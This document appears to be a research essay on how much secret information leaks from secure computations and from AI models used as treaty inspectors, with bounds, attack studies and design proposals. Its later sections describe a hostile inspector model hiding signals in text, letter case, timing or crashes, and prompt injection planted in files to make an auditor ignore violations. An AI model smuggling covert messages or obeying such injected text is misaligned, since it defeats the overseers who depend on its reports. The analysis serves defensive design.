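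Five contributors give somewhat less protection than five spectators, because one contributor is the attacker and another is the target, which leaves only three spectators. For three spectators, the formula gives a loss of about 0.21 bits, or 7% of 3 bits. If two contributors attack together, only two spectators remain and the loss is about 10%.

The losses in bits are more reliable than the percentages, which depend on the target's starting entropy. With uniform inputs and 8 bits of starting entropy, two spectators are enough for the 5% limit and nine for the 1% limit. For the continuous distributions, changing the unit of money changes the percentage, because it changes the starting entropy but not the loss in bits.

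*On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) is about quantum protocols, but it also calculates what an ordinary sum reveals, whatever protocol computes it. The calculation assumes independent inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, and an observer who contributes none of them. The sum reveals 0.721 bits about each input when there are two, 0.316 when there are three, 0.076 when there are ten and 0.015 when there are 50. For large groups the leakage is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of inputs, and it never reaches zero. A participant can subtract its own number, so in a group of three it learns 0.721 bits about each of the others. These figures are averages, and some sums reveal more, such as a total of 0, which would reveal every input exactly.

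Repeating a computation adds to the risk. The three developers found that they had 67 thousand chips altogether. If P and Q later calculate a total without R and publish the result, 55 thousand, anyone who has seen both totals can subtract one from the other and learn that R has 12 thousand. R couldn't have stopped the later calculation.

Baccarini and colleagues studied the less extreme case in which some of the spectators change between two runs, while the salaries of the target and the shared spectators stay the same. With ten spectators in each run, they measured the target's extra loss from the second run as a percentage of the loss from the first.

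| Share of spectators in both runs | Extra loss if the target joins both runs | Extra loss if the target joins only the first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 23.5% | 52.3% |

If the same spectators return without the target, the two answers together fully expose the target's salary. If the target returns with them, the second answer is the same as the first and reveals nothing new. The researchers recommend replacing about half of the spectators, which protects the target reasonably well whether or not the target returns. To allow for an overlap of 40% to 60%, they would raise the number of spectators from five to seven for the 5% limit, and from 24 to 33 for the 1% limit.

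### Deciding when to refuse

Mardziel and colleagues developed a method for participants to judge whether a particular computation is safe for them. Each participant sets a knowledge threshold, the highest probability it will let anyone else assign to any possible value of its secret. Before agreeing to a question, it works out what probabilities the others would assign after each possible answer, and it refuses if any of them would exceed the threshold.

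Suppose A sets a threshold of 1/5 in the running example. The verdict "over it" would leave B with four possible sizes, each with probability 1/4, so A must refuse the question. A must refuse even if its run is only size 3, when the true answer, "within the limit", would leave B with 12 possibilities. If A refused only when the true answer was "over it", B could infer the answer from the refusal. When A considers every possible answer, B can predict the refusal without knowing A's secret, so B learns nothing from it.

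The same rule stops the four-question search. With a threshold of 1/4, A would answer B's first two questions, which leave four possible sizes. It would refuse the third, because either answer would leave only two.

The calculation is harder when B also has a secret input, because A can't tell exactly what B would learn. Mardziel and colleagues offer two solutions. With belief sets, A considers every input that B might have and refuses if any of them would let B learn too much. With belief tracking, the parties do the check inside the secure computation, using their real inputs. Each party then privately receives either the answer or a refusal.

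The researchers compared the methods on a question about three people, each worth between $10 million and $100 million. The question was whether the first is at least as rich as each of the others. If she has only $10 million and the answer is yes, she learns that the others have exactly $10 million too. Because of this one case, belief sets would make the participants refuse the question at any threshold below certainty. But in at least three quarters of the situations the researchers examined, nobody's belief about another person's exact wealth rose from its starting level of about 1% to more than about 6%. With belief tracking, a threshold of 6% would therefore allow the question in most cases. The researchers simulated belief tracking with a trusted party and expected a real secure version to be very slow.

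Asking a vaguer question also reduces the leakage. In another test, three participants with secret numbers from 1 to 100 asked whether all three numbers were within some distance w of their average. With w set to 0, a yes means that the numbers are equal, so everyone learns the others' numbers. With w set to 2, no participant could be more than 25% sure of another's number, and with w set to 16, the maximum was below 5%. However, participants also learn less from a yes about how similar their numbers are when w is larger.

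Both methods assume that participants follow the protocol, don't communicate outside it, and don't choose questions based on their own secrets, since such a question could itself give something away. Most importantly for rivals, each participant also needs a sound estimate of what the others already believe. Mardziel and colleagues suggest census data as a starting point for personal information such as birthdays and incomes, but a state has no such source for what a foreign intelligence service knows. If A doesn't know about B's satellite images, A may agree to a question whose answer gives A's secret away.

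### Searchable encryption

In the examples so far, the leakage came from an output the parties wanted. Cryptographers also accept extra leakage to make a protocol faster, and searchable encryption is the best-studied case. A client encrypts its documents, stores them on a server it doesn't trust, and later sends encrypted requests for the documents that contain a particular word. The server finds those documents without decrypting anything.

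Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz (2020), in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks*, explain that a search can reveal almost nothing if it takes time proportional to the size of the whole collection. This is too slow for large collections, so practical designs leak some information, which their designers list in a leakage profile. In the terms of the ideal functionality, the profile is the extra leakage L(x) that the simulator receives. Common entries are:

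- the search pattern, which shows whether two searches are for the same word
- the access pattern, which shows which encrypted documents match each search
- the co-occurrence pattern, which shows how many documents match both of two searches
- the volume pattern, which shows the sizes of the matching documents

The lists contain no text from the documents, but an attacker can combine them with outside knowledge. If the attacker knows that "merger" and "lawyer" appear together in 312 documents, it can look for two encrypted searches with 312 matches in common. As it observes more searches, fewer ways of matching words to searches fit what it knows. Researchers call this a leakage-abuse attack, because it exploits leakage that the designers allowed, without breaking the encryption.

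Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu built the first such attack in 2012. They assumed the server knew the content of a small share of the searches and some statistics about the documents. According to *Obfuscated Access and Search Patterns in Searchable Encryption* (2021), the attack recovered the words in the searches with more than 90% accuracy.

This result was much too strong. Cash and colleagues found that the data used to prepare the attack was not independent of the data used to test it. When they repeated the test with independent data, the attack recovered nothing. It worked reasonably well only if the attacker already had at least 95% of the client's documents, and Blackstone and colleagues regard attacks that require this much prior knowledge as mainly of theoretical interest.

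Blackstone and colleagues then designed attacks that need far less knowledge of the data and tested them on emails from the energy company Enron. For words that appear in many emails, an attack based on the access pattern recovered about 70% of the searches when the attacker knew only 5% of the emails. An attack that used only the sizes of the matching emails did about as well. But when the client searched for words that appear in just one or two emails, the access-pattern attack recovered only about 20% of the searches even if the attacker had every email, and the size-based attack failed completely.

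Oblivious RAM hides which stored items a client reads, but it can still reveal how much data the client retrieves. Many researchers had recommended it as protection against leakage-abuse attacks. An attacker who can add documents to the collection, for example by sending the client emails, can choose their sizes so that a search for each word returns a recognisable amount of data. Blackstone and colleagues needed to add only 4 to 16 kilobytes to identify the word in a search.

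An exact leakage profile does show designers which information they need to hide. They can pad documents to hide their sizes, or use a scheme that reveals only the combined size of the results from several searches. Blackstone and colleagues tested such a scheme against an attacker that knew all the documents and tried every combination of words. The attack almost never succeeded once each group contained four or more searches. But the client needs more storage or has to wait longer for results. Hiding one pattern may also leave another exposed. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (2026) cites work by Oya and Kerschbaum in which repeated searches still leaked information after a client had hidden its access pattern.

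Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, applied the idea to encrypted vector search, which finds records by meaning rather than by exact words. The client turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for records with similar meanings. In the systems they attacked, the server cannot read the records, embeddings or searches. It sees only the identifiers of the records that each search returns. The leakage from M searches is therefore exactly

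L = (I₁, I₂, …, I_M)

where I₁ is the set of identifiers returned by the first search, and so on.

Records on the same subject tend to appear in the same results. In an example with seven medical records and five searches, records 5 and 6 always appear together, while records 4 and 5 share only one of the four searches that return either of them. An attacker who compares all the pairs can separate the records into two groups. A few records with known diagnoses, or public figures on how common each diagnosis is, may then be enough to tell which group is about heart disease and which is about skin disease.

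When the attacker knew the subject labels of 1% of the records, the attack identified the labels of 84.3%, 64.9%, 47.0% and 27.8% of the observed records in four collections of text and images. When the attacker knew only how common each subject was, the attack correctly labelled 66.9% of the records in a collection of news articles, but 36.1% in a collection of questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues could describe the leakage in one line before running any attack, and it had the same form for every collection, but they needed experiments to find out how much harm it could do.

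### Who should choose a safe function

Many cryptographers would reply that the parties, not the protocol's designer, are responsible for choosing a safe function. The protocol then computes that function and reveals only its output. This division of labour lets a designer prove one general protocol secure for every function. The designer can't know what each observer already knows or could do with the output.

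Recent protocol papers divide the work this way. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* notes that reducing the leakage of a sum would require changing the function, for example by adding noise, and does not pursue this. *BlindStep* (2026), which presents a protocol for reasoning jointly over private data, calls what an agreed output reveals "functionality-induced output leakage". If the parties fix all their settings in advance, the leakage from a series of runs is the list of what each run leaks. If they choose later settings after seeing earlier outputs, as B does in its four-question search, *BlindStep* leaves the problem to the application that uses the protocol.

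The reply is convincing for agreed outputs, but it also means that a proof of security doesn't show that a secret will stay secret. Someone else has to check the function, and Baccarini and colleagues say people currently have only a limited ability to do so. Mardziel and colleagues found that almost all earlier work on secure computation took the function as given.

The reply is weaker for searchable encryption. The client wanted its documents, and the designers chose to reveal the access pattern to the server to make the scheme faster. Cryptographers took responsibility for that choice by studying the attacks and designing schemes that leak less. They have also developed tools for restricting the function itself, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output.

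A and B would have to negotiate the missing check as part of the treaty, agreeing on the limit, who may change it and how often B may ask. Because F is exact, they could calculate the leakage of any proposed rule before A disclosed anything, but only by assuming a prior for B. A would have to estimate that prior from what it knew about B's intelligence services, and B would have good reason to hide how much those services had found out.

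## Defining leakage for an AI inspector

In a cryptographic protocol, the function computed is F, the question the parties want answered. With an AI inspector, the parties describe F in words, and the model computes something that only usually agrees with it. The parties must therefore decide how much of the inspector's output B has a right to before anyone can say how much it leaks. They could give B a right to whatever the model writes, or only to the correct answer to F. They could instead list facts that B must not learn, or rely on shared norms about which disclosures are appropriate.

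### Permitting whatever the model writes

The parties can make the model the agreed function. They fix its internal values, its prompt and its random seed, a number that determines every random choice the model makes. The output is then a function M(x) of the records x alone, and the parties agree to release it. The simulator definition applies unchanged. In the ideal version, a trusted party runs M and hands over the result, and a protocol that ran the model under encryption could match this exactly.

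But nobody knows what M(x) reveals. A and B could calculate the leakage in advance for the treaty limit, but to do so for M they would have to run the model on every set of records that A might have. Otherwise, they can't rule out that M copies A's training log into its output for some of those sets.

B could also exploit the fixed settings. It knows the model, the prompt and the seed, so it can invent a set of records, run M on them and compare the result with the inspector's report. If the two differ by even one word, the invented records aren't A's. If a 300-word report matches exactly, B has probably guessed most of what affected the wording. Keeping the seed secret would prevent exact matching, but B could still work out which of its invented sets of records made the report most likely.

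### Permitting only the correct answer

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem with approximations, which they use when a function takes too long to compute exactly. *Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations* (Feigenbaum, Ishai and colleagues, 2006) showed that a good approximation can leak even if a secure protocol computes it. Suppose the three developers add up their chips with a program that changes the last binary digit of the total, if necessary, to match the last binary digit of P's number. The true total is 67 and P has 20, so the program outputs 66. The answer is wrong by only 1, but everyone who sees it learns that P's number is even.

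Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore added a condition on the approximation itself, which they call functional privacy. There must be an efficient program S that, for every input x, takes only the exact answer f(x) and produces an output indistinguishable from the approximate answer. An AI inspector is also an approximation, with M as the approximate function and F as the exact one.

The condition is easier to test in terms of pairs of records. Let the seed be random, and let M(x) now stand for the probabilities of the inspector's possible outputs when it reads records x. The distance between two such sets of probabilities is

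d(M(x), M(x′)) = ½ Σ |Pr[M(x) = y] − Pr[M(x′) = y]|

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The same-answer rule is that

d(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ ε whenever F(x) = F(x′).

If ε = 0, each output would have the same probability for size 2 as for size 12. If ε = 0.1, the probability of any output or group of outputs could differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two sizes.

This rule is nearly equivalent to requiring that a simulator exist that sees only F's answer. If the simulator's output distribution is always within distance δ of the inspector's, then M(x) and M(x′) are within 2δ of each other whenever x and x′ have the same answer, because both are within δ of the simulator's output distribution for that answer.

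Conversely, suppose the inspector obeys the same-answer rule. Given an answer, the simulator finds any set of records that produces it, runs the inspector on them and releases the output. By the rule, this output is within ε of what the inspector would have written about the real records.

However, the simulator must be able to find matching records. *Foundations of Garbled Circuits* (Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway, 2012) proves a similar result for garbled circuits. Security by simulation always implies that an adversary can't distinguish inputs with the same output, but the converse requires an efficient way to find a matching input. For example, suppose F scrambles each input x into a different output that nobody can unscramble. An inspector that printed x in full would obey the same-answer rule, because there would be no pairs to compare. But no efficient simulator could recover x from F(x).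 This isn't a problem for a yes-or-no question, because the simulator's designer can prepare one set of records for each answer in advance.

A one-word verdict doesn't guarantee a small ε. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that rounding an approximation generally doesn't make it private, because two inputs with the same exact answer may have approximations that round differently. An inspector that reports "over it" whenever it estimates the chance of a violation at above 50% is also rounding. If its estimate is 45% for one compliant site and 55% for another, the two sites get opposite verdicts, and ε is 1.

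It may also be impossible to remove the excess completely. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite a result by Halevi and others about the smallest set of points that touches every edge of a graph. Good approximations of its size exist, but no useful approximation is functionally private. If the output is allowed to leak one additional bit, an approximation within a factor of four becomes possible.

### Measuring the excess in bits

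The same-answer rule concerns the worst pair of records. To measure the average, let X be the secret records, drawn according to B's prior, and let Y be the inspector's output. Excess leakage is then the conditional mutual information

I(X; Y | F(X)) = H(Y | F(X)) − H(Y | X).

H(Y | F(X)) is how uncertain the output remains to someone who knows only the correct answer. H(Y | X) is how uncertain it remains to someone who knows all the records, so it comes only from the model's random choices. The difference is due to facts in the records other than the correct answer. Total leakage is the sum of a permitted part and an excess:

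I(X; Y) = I(F(X); Y) + I(X; Y | F(X)).

Earlier work on two-party computation shows why a measure of unnecessary disclosure should hold the answer fixed. Bar-Yehuda, Chor and colleagues (1993), in *Privacy, Additional Information, and Communication*, studied how much two people must reveal about their inputs to compute a function together. Jakoby and Liśkiewicz, in *Revealing Additional Information in Two-Party Computations*, found that the measures from that work can't distinguish a private protocol from a wasteful one. In their example, Alice should learn Bob's number if hers is zero, and otherwise get only a fixed symbol. Bob can send his number only after hearing that Alice has zero, or he can always send it. The older measures give both protocols the same score, because Alice learns Bob's number under both when she has zero. Jakoby and Liśkiewicz instead fix Alice's input and the result,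 and count the message patterns she might see. When her number isn't zero, there is one pattern if Bob waits, but one for each of his possible numbers if he always sends it.

An inspector can have excess leakage even when it outputs a single word. Suppose half of all compliant sites also do secret defence work unrelated to the treaty. The logs from this work look unusual, and the inspector sometimes mistakes them for signs of a violation.

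| Compliant site | Chance of "within the limit" | Chance of "over it" |
|---|---|---|
| No defence work | 100% | 0% |
| Defence work | 90% | 10% |

Across all compliant sites, the chance of a false "over it" is 5%, so the verdict has an entropy of 0.286 bits. Once someone knows whether the site does defence work, the remaining entropy is 0 in one case and 0.469 bits in the other, or 0.234 bits on average. The excess leakage is the difference, about 0.052 bits.

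This average comes mostly from rare but very revealing verdicts. If a compliant site gets the verdict "over the limit" and a follow-up inspection clears it, B knows for certain that the site does defence work. If the verdict is "within the limit", the probability of defence work falls only from 50% to about 47%. On average, B's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 55%.

The follow-up matters because the formula assumes B knows the correct answer. Suppose a quarter of all sites are over the limit, the inspector always catches them, and half of them also do defence work. Before any follow-up, a verdict of "over the limit" raises the probability of defence work only to about 57%, because most such verdicts are correct. The formula gives the excess for someone who eventually learns the truth, as a treaty partner probably would.

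Repeated inspections increase the leakage if the model makes new random choices each time. A compliant site with defence work has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 inspections, while a site without defence work has no chance of one. In general, k independent inspections can multiply ε by up to k. Cryptographers can usually ignore this because their ε is negligible, but an inspector's might be 0.01 or 0.1.

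Ordinary measures of accuracy don't show this leakage. An inspector that gave false alarms at 5% of compliant sites, whatever work they did, would make just as many mistakes, but those mistakes would reveal nothing about defence work. In the three-colouring test that Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the question was exact and the output was YES or NO. The model judged only 35% of the colourings correctly and accepted 14% of the valid ones. These published percentages don't show how much the verdict revealed about which valid colouring the model had read. If the model accepted each valid colouring with the same 14% chance, the verdict revealed nothing about this, but if it always accepted certain valid colourings and always rejected the others, the excess could be as high as 0.58 bits.

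Language models make mistakes that depend on irrelevant facts. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns with and without a little context that should not have mattered. The context caused large, systematic shifts in their choices, and even the gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person had an effect.

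### Borderline sites

Better training might stop the inspector from being misled by defence work. Borderline sites are a harder problem, because even a good judge makes more mistakes close to the limit. Suppose an inspector is always right about sizes 1 to 11 but wrongly reports size 12 as "over it" 30% of the time. If all the compliant sizes are equally likely, the excess leakage at compliant sites is about 0.095 bits, nearly twice as much as in the defence example. Whenever a follow-up clears a site after a false alarm, B learns that the site's size is 12.

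The parties could accept this and write it into the ideal functionality. The simulator would then receive the correct verdict and a note of whether the size was 12 or 13, and the same-answer rule would apply only to records that match in both. A third verdict, "too close to call", would openly give B much the same information. Both solutions make the definition workable by giving B more information, and A may consider its distance from the limit more sensitive than the verdict. A could avoid the problem by keeping its runs well below the limit, but it would give up some of the training that the treaty allows.

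### Verdicts with reasons

B may also want evidence for an unfavourable verdict. Suppose A has 100 numbered logs and the inspector must name one that shows a violation. If several do, any of them is a correct answer, and the inspector's choice can leak information. If the inspector always names the first log with a violation and it names log 40, B learns that logs 1 to 39 are clean.

In *How Should We Solve Search Problems Privately?*, Beimel, Malkin and colleagues study questions with several correct answers. They start from the minimal rule that two inputs with the same set of correct answers must give indistinguishable outputs. An inspector that names the first violation obeys this rule, so they regard the rule as too weak for most uses. Choosing a violation at random reveals less in a single inspection, but if the inspector chooses again at each inspection, B will eventually see all the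 violations.

Beimel and colleagues suggest making the random choice depend on a fixed secret seed, so that the inspector gives the same answer every time it sees the same set of violations. In one version, it chooses independently for each set, so B may notice a change if A corrects a single log. In another, similar sets usually get the same answer. The inspector can do this by putting all the logs in a secret random order and naming the violation that comes first. If logs 40, 71, 90 and 95 show violations and A corrects log 95, the answer stays the same with probability 3/4.

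These methods work for log numbers because the parties can say exactly which answers are correct. An inspector that explains the violation in log 40 in its own words could give many acceptable explanations, and it might mention an unusual training method in some but not others. To apply the same-answer rule, the parties would have to make the explanation part of F, for example by agreeing on a short list of standard reasons.

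### Listing what B must not learn

A might find it more natural to list its secrets, such as its training method, its chip supplier and whether it does defence work. The requirement would then be that no observer can guess any listed fact noticeably better after seeing the output than before.

Taken literally, this can rule out even a perfect inspector. Suppose A lists whether its run is larger than size 8. B starts with a 50% chance of guessing this correctly, and a correct verdict raises the chance to 75% on average. The comparison should therefore be with someone who already knows the correct verdict. A list can then forbid B from learning more than the verdict reveals, without forbidding the verdict itself.

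Facts can also leak in combination. Suppose A has two secret yes-or-no facts that are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. If the inspector reveals only whether the two answers match, B can't guess either one any better than before. But if B later learns one from another source, it knows both. The requirement would have to cover combinations of facts and what B might learn later.

The main weakness of a list is that it may be incomplete. If an inspector learned from the logs that A's cooling system fails in hot weather, it could report this without breaking any rule if nobody had put it on the list. The same-answer rule does cover such a fact. A simulator given only the correct verdict can imitate the inspector's output to within ε, so the output can raise B's chance of guessing any fact by at most ε beyond what the correct verdict allows. A would also have to give its list to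 the inspector in confidence, because an entry such as "our method for training across two sites" would reveal to B that the method exists.

Even so, a list gives testers something definite to look for. They need to look for more than exact quotations. Duddu and He distinguish verbatim leakage, where the model repeats secret text, from semantic leakage, where it conveys the meaning in other words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) test for semantic leakage by having one model write a story while keeping a word secret, and a second model try to pick the word from two options. Testers can also use this kind of test to estimate ε. If the guesser is right 60% of the time about two equally likely secrets that should make no difference, ε must be at least 0.2. But if the guesser does no better than chance, a better guesser might still succeed.

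### Appropriate flows of information

People often judge whether a disclosure is appropriate without consulting a list of what may be disclosed. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the terms on which the sender shares it. The norms for judging the flow come from the social setting, such as medicine or friendship.

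Researchers have applied the theory to AI assistants that handle personal information. Shumailov and colleagues cite one such paper, by Ghalebikesabi and others (2024), when they say that a model must be aligned with its users' expectations. An inspector trained this way might recognise that it should not tell B about a fault in the cooling system or an employee's medical certificate in the records, even if nobody had listed these as secrets.

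Two rival states, however, share few norms. A may think that B should learn only the verdict, while B may think it has a right to know how A came so close to the limit. If the treaty settles the matter, what counts as leakage depends mostly on the treaty's wording, which the inspector still has to interpret.

Contextual integrity also concerns the kind of information that someone passes on, which can differ from what the recipient infers. In the defence example, the inspector sends B a compliance verdict under the treaty's terms, so the flow looks appropriate, but B can learn from a false alarm that the site does defence work. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing F or listing secrets than for measuring what an output reveals.

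### Does imprecise language rule out a bound?

The same-answer rule works only if a correct answer exists. Shumailov and colleagues argue that it is "not necessarily possible" to translate a request in ordinary language precisely into a function F, and that nobody can therefore fully prove completeness or soundness. For an inspector, completeness would mean passing every compliant site, and soundness would mean failing every site in violation.

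Both of these properties concern correctness. If competent judges disagree about whether a way of storing passwords "would endanger customers", nobody can prove that the inspector answered correctly. But it may still be possible to limit how much the answer reveals. Total leakage, I(X; Y), doesn't depend on F, and the excess is part of that total, so the excess can't be larger than the total however the question is read. A verdict with two possible words reveals at most 1 bit on average, so the excess is also at most 1 bit.

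The parties can also agree that certain facts are irrelevant without settling the whole question. No reasonable reading of the regulator's question about passwords depends on the company's sales figures. The parties could therefore require output probabilities to be within ε of each other for any two sets of records that differ only in their sales figures. This is a same-answer rule for pairs that everyone agrees should get the same answer. It limits how much someone who already knows everything else in the records can learn about sales from the verdict.

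So imprecise language rules out a general proof of correctness but not a bound on leakage. In disputed cases, the excess can't be measured exactly because there is no correct answer to subtract from the total. Shumailov and colleagues' observation that defining leakage is "inherently challenging for unstructured inputs" fits those cases. It is also difficult to prove that a particular model has a small ε, because the model is too large for anyone to check its behaviour on every pair of records, even if the question were exact.

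The parties could try to define F exactly by naming a panel. A chooses one expert, B chooses another, and the two experts choose a third. F(x) is then whatever the majority would decide after reading the records. Courts and arbitrators settle vague questions in a similar way. The parties could compare the inspector with the panel on invented or declassified records, but they couldn't do so on A's real records without showing those records to the panel, which they wanted to avoid.

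A panel also makes some of the leakage permitted. If the experts tend to mistake defence work for a violation, an inspector that copies them has no excess leakage by definition, even though B can learn about defence work from its verdicts. The parties would then be accepting the panel's habits, much as they accept the model's when they permit whatever it writes. However, they can question the experts about their reasons and replace one whose judgement they distrust.

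A panel may also give different verdicts on the same records on different days. Suppose it would say "over the limit" 51% of the time for one site and 49% of the time for another. A single verdict would reveal almost nothing about which site's records the panel had read. An inspector that always gave the panel's more likely verdict would say "over the limit" for the first site and "within the limit" for the second, so its verdict would always reveal which of the two it had read. If B is entitled only to a single verdict from the panel, the inspector leaks more than the panel because it is more consistent. Defining F as the more likely verdict permits this leakage, but someone then has to determine that verdict for cases that are almost evenly split.

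The parties could limit the same-answer rule to records on which the panel would be unanimous, and would be again if it met a second time. For these records, a simulator given only the panel's verdict should be able to imitate the inspector. For the other records, A would have to rely on the number of possible outputs to limit the total leakage.

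## Limiting the inspector to a few fixed answers

A limit on the number of possible outputs protects A even if the inspector is incompetent, or if B's intelligence service secretly built it. Suppose B asks k questions, and a program outside the model blocks every reply except N fixed answers. B then receives one of Nᵏ possible lists of answers. A quantity with M possible values has at most log₂ M bits of entropy, so if X stands for A's secret records and T for the list of answers,

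I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) ≤ H(T) ≤ log₂ Nᵏ = k log₂ N.

This derivation holds however the model chooses its answers. It also holds if B picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, because B still receives only the answers.

The same count limits B's chance of guessing the secret. Before any inspection, B could pick one of the Nᵏ lists at random and guess as if the inspector had sent it. B would pick the list the inspector would actually send with probability 1/Nᵏ, so receiving that list can multiply B's chance of a correct guess by at most Nᵏ. A single yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double that chance.

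Both limits are averages over the possible answers, so a rare answer can reveal more, as "over it" does in the running example.

### From one bit to a kilobyte

| What the inspector may report | Possible outputs | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| "Within the limit", or "over it" with one of 15 standard reasons | 16 | 4 bits |
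| 40 answers with four options each | 4⁴⁰ | 80 bits |
| 256 yes-or-no answers | 2²⁵⁶ | 256 bits |
| A 500-token report with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 bits |

Many cryptographic keys are 256 bits long, so 256 yes-or-no answers are enough to give B an entire key, one bit at a time. The 500-token report is about a kilobyte and could hold about 32 such keys. Most possible 500-token sequences are gibberish, but they count toward this capacity unless a program outside the model rejects them. Language models can also hide messages in text that reads normally, so a human reader might not notice them.

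Designers can easily allow more outputs than the question needs. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, two companies want to know how many of five customer age ranges they both target, and the inspector may output only a floating-point number. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, which carries at most 2.6 bits. A floating-point number usually has 32 bits, and a hostile model could use nearly all of them to leak information.

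*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that limits how many bits B can learn. One AI model acts for B and asks questions about A's files. An auditing model reads the files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a hard-coded filter checks that each reply is one of these four words. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so B can learn at most 80 bits in a session of 40 questions. Rowstron concludes that B can't reconstruct a 256-bit key or the internal values of an AI model. This is correct for one session, because at least 176 bits of a random key would remain unknown. Four sessions would allow 320 bits, so A needs to limit the total number of questions over the whole life of the agreement.

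### What else the parties must fix

The count has to include everything about a reply that B can observe. Rowstron's filter releases only lower-case words, because if "True" and "true" could both get through, the model could use the capital letter to send an extra bit.

The timing of a reply can reveal more than the reply itself. When Rowstron had the prototype audit its own code, it took 16 seconds to answer whether a certain folder existed and 126 seconds to answer whether the code had a clear folder structure. If B can time replies to the nearest second and they take between 16 and 126 seconds, each of the four words has 111 possible reply times. That makes 444 possible observations per question, or 8.8 bits, so 40 questions could reveal 352 bits instead of 80. Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. He considers random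 network delays a natural defence when the auditing model runs on a remote server. These delays would obscure small accidental differences in timing, but a hostile model could still send signals by delaying some answers much longer than others.

A refusal or a crash is also a possible answer. The program outside the model can send "error" at the usual time whenever it has no valid reply, so B can't tell refusals, crashes and overlong calculations apart. "Error" still counts as one of the N answers, because a hostile model can crash on purpose.

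The parties must also fix the number of questions in advance, because A's decision to allow or refuse extra ones could be a signal.

### Simmons and the missile silos

Arms-control researchers discovered in the 1970s how easily a short message can carry a hidden one. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the messages only if they had digital signatures that it could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could themselves contain a covert channel, a way to hide a message inside a permitted output, which he called a subliminal channel.

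ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan in more detail. The United States would keep moving 100 missiles and many dummies between the silos, so that a Soviet first strike couldn't target the real ones. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When the Soviet Union sent a query, the unit would reply "missile" or "no missile" and add a cryptographic checksum to prove the reply was genuine. Simmons worked at Sandia, a laboratory helping to design the hardware. He realised that the Soviet designers could make the module hide information about a missile's location in the checksum.

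Some signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message. If there are four for "missile", a module can send 2 hidden bits by choosing among them, and all four pass every check. Identifying one silo out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The count at the start of this section would have exposed the problem, because each valid combination of message and signature is a possible output, and there are more than two. According to Simmons, the hidden capacity grew from a couple of bits in the earliest schemes to potentially a couple of hundred in the most popular schemes of the 1990s.

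Simmons's account is the only source for the story, and ScienceBlogs could not reconstruct the original attack from it. One ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the arms treaty of the time required any cut in Minuteman missiles, so Simmons may have confused them with another type. According to ScienceBlogs, the US National Security Agency thought the attack would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

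AI inspections can have the same weakness. Rowstron's prototype gives B a signed certificate with every answer, and the 80-bit limit covers only the answers. In Cankaya's design, B's network monitors send out signed hashes of A's traffic. A can recompute a hash to confirm that it contains nothing extra, but A can't recompute a signature without B's secret key. A scheme with only one valid signature for each message would solve this, because A could check the signature with the public key and know that no other signature would have been valid.

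### How much damage a few bits can do

The bound limits how many bits B can learn, but not which ones. A hostile inspector could use its one bit to tell B whether A's missile submarines are in port. One session in Rowstron's system allows 80 bits, and 49 are enough to reveal the location of a secret site anywhere on Earth to within a square metre.

The bound best protects secrets that are long and random. One bit of information about a 256-bit key still leaves 2²⁵⁵ possibilities. But the size of A's training run is only a 4-bit secret, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal it completely.

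When the question is exact, A already knows the right answer and can recognize a false verdict. If A complies with the limit, a hostile inspector can send a hidden signal only by falsely reporting that A is over the limit, and A will notice this false alarm. Suppose B may order 40 inspections, but A ends them at the second false alarm. There can be no false alarms, one in any of 40 places, or two in any of 780 pairs of places. With these 821 possible histories, the inspector can reveal at most 9.7 bits, compared with 40 bits for 40 unrestricted answers. This works only if A sees every verdict and the inspector has no harmless-looking alternative such as "unsure". If the question is loosely worded, A also can't always be certain that an alarm was false.

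### Verdicts without reasons

If the inspector accuses a developer of breaking a treaty, the developer will want to know why, and B will want evidence before it acts. A one-word verdict gives neither of them anything to check. Rowstron's prototype therefore records the auditing model's full reasoning and everything it read, encrypts this record with A's public key, and gives both sides a copy. A can open the record to contest a verdict, for example in court, but B can read it only if A cooperates.

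This arrangement helps A appeal against a false alarm, but it doesn't help B much with a false "true". A could hide text in its files that instructs the auditing model to ignore violations, and Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this kind of attack, called prompt injection. The hidden text would leave a permanent trace, because both sides sign a chain of hashes that covers every file the model reads, and A can't alter a file after the audit begins. That trace might deter a company that fears a court order to open the record, but two rival states have no such court unless their treaty creates one.

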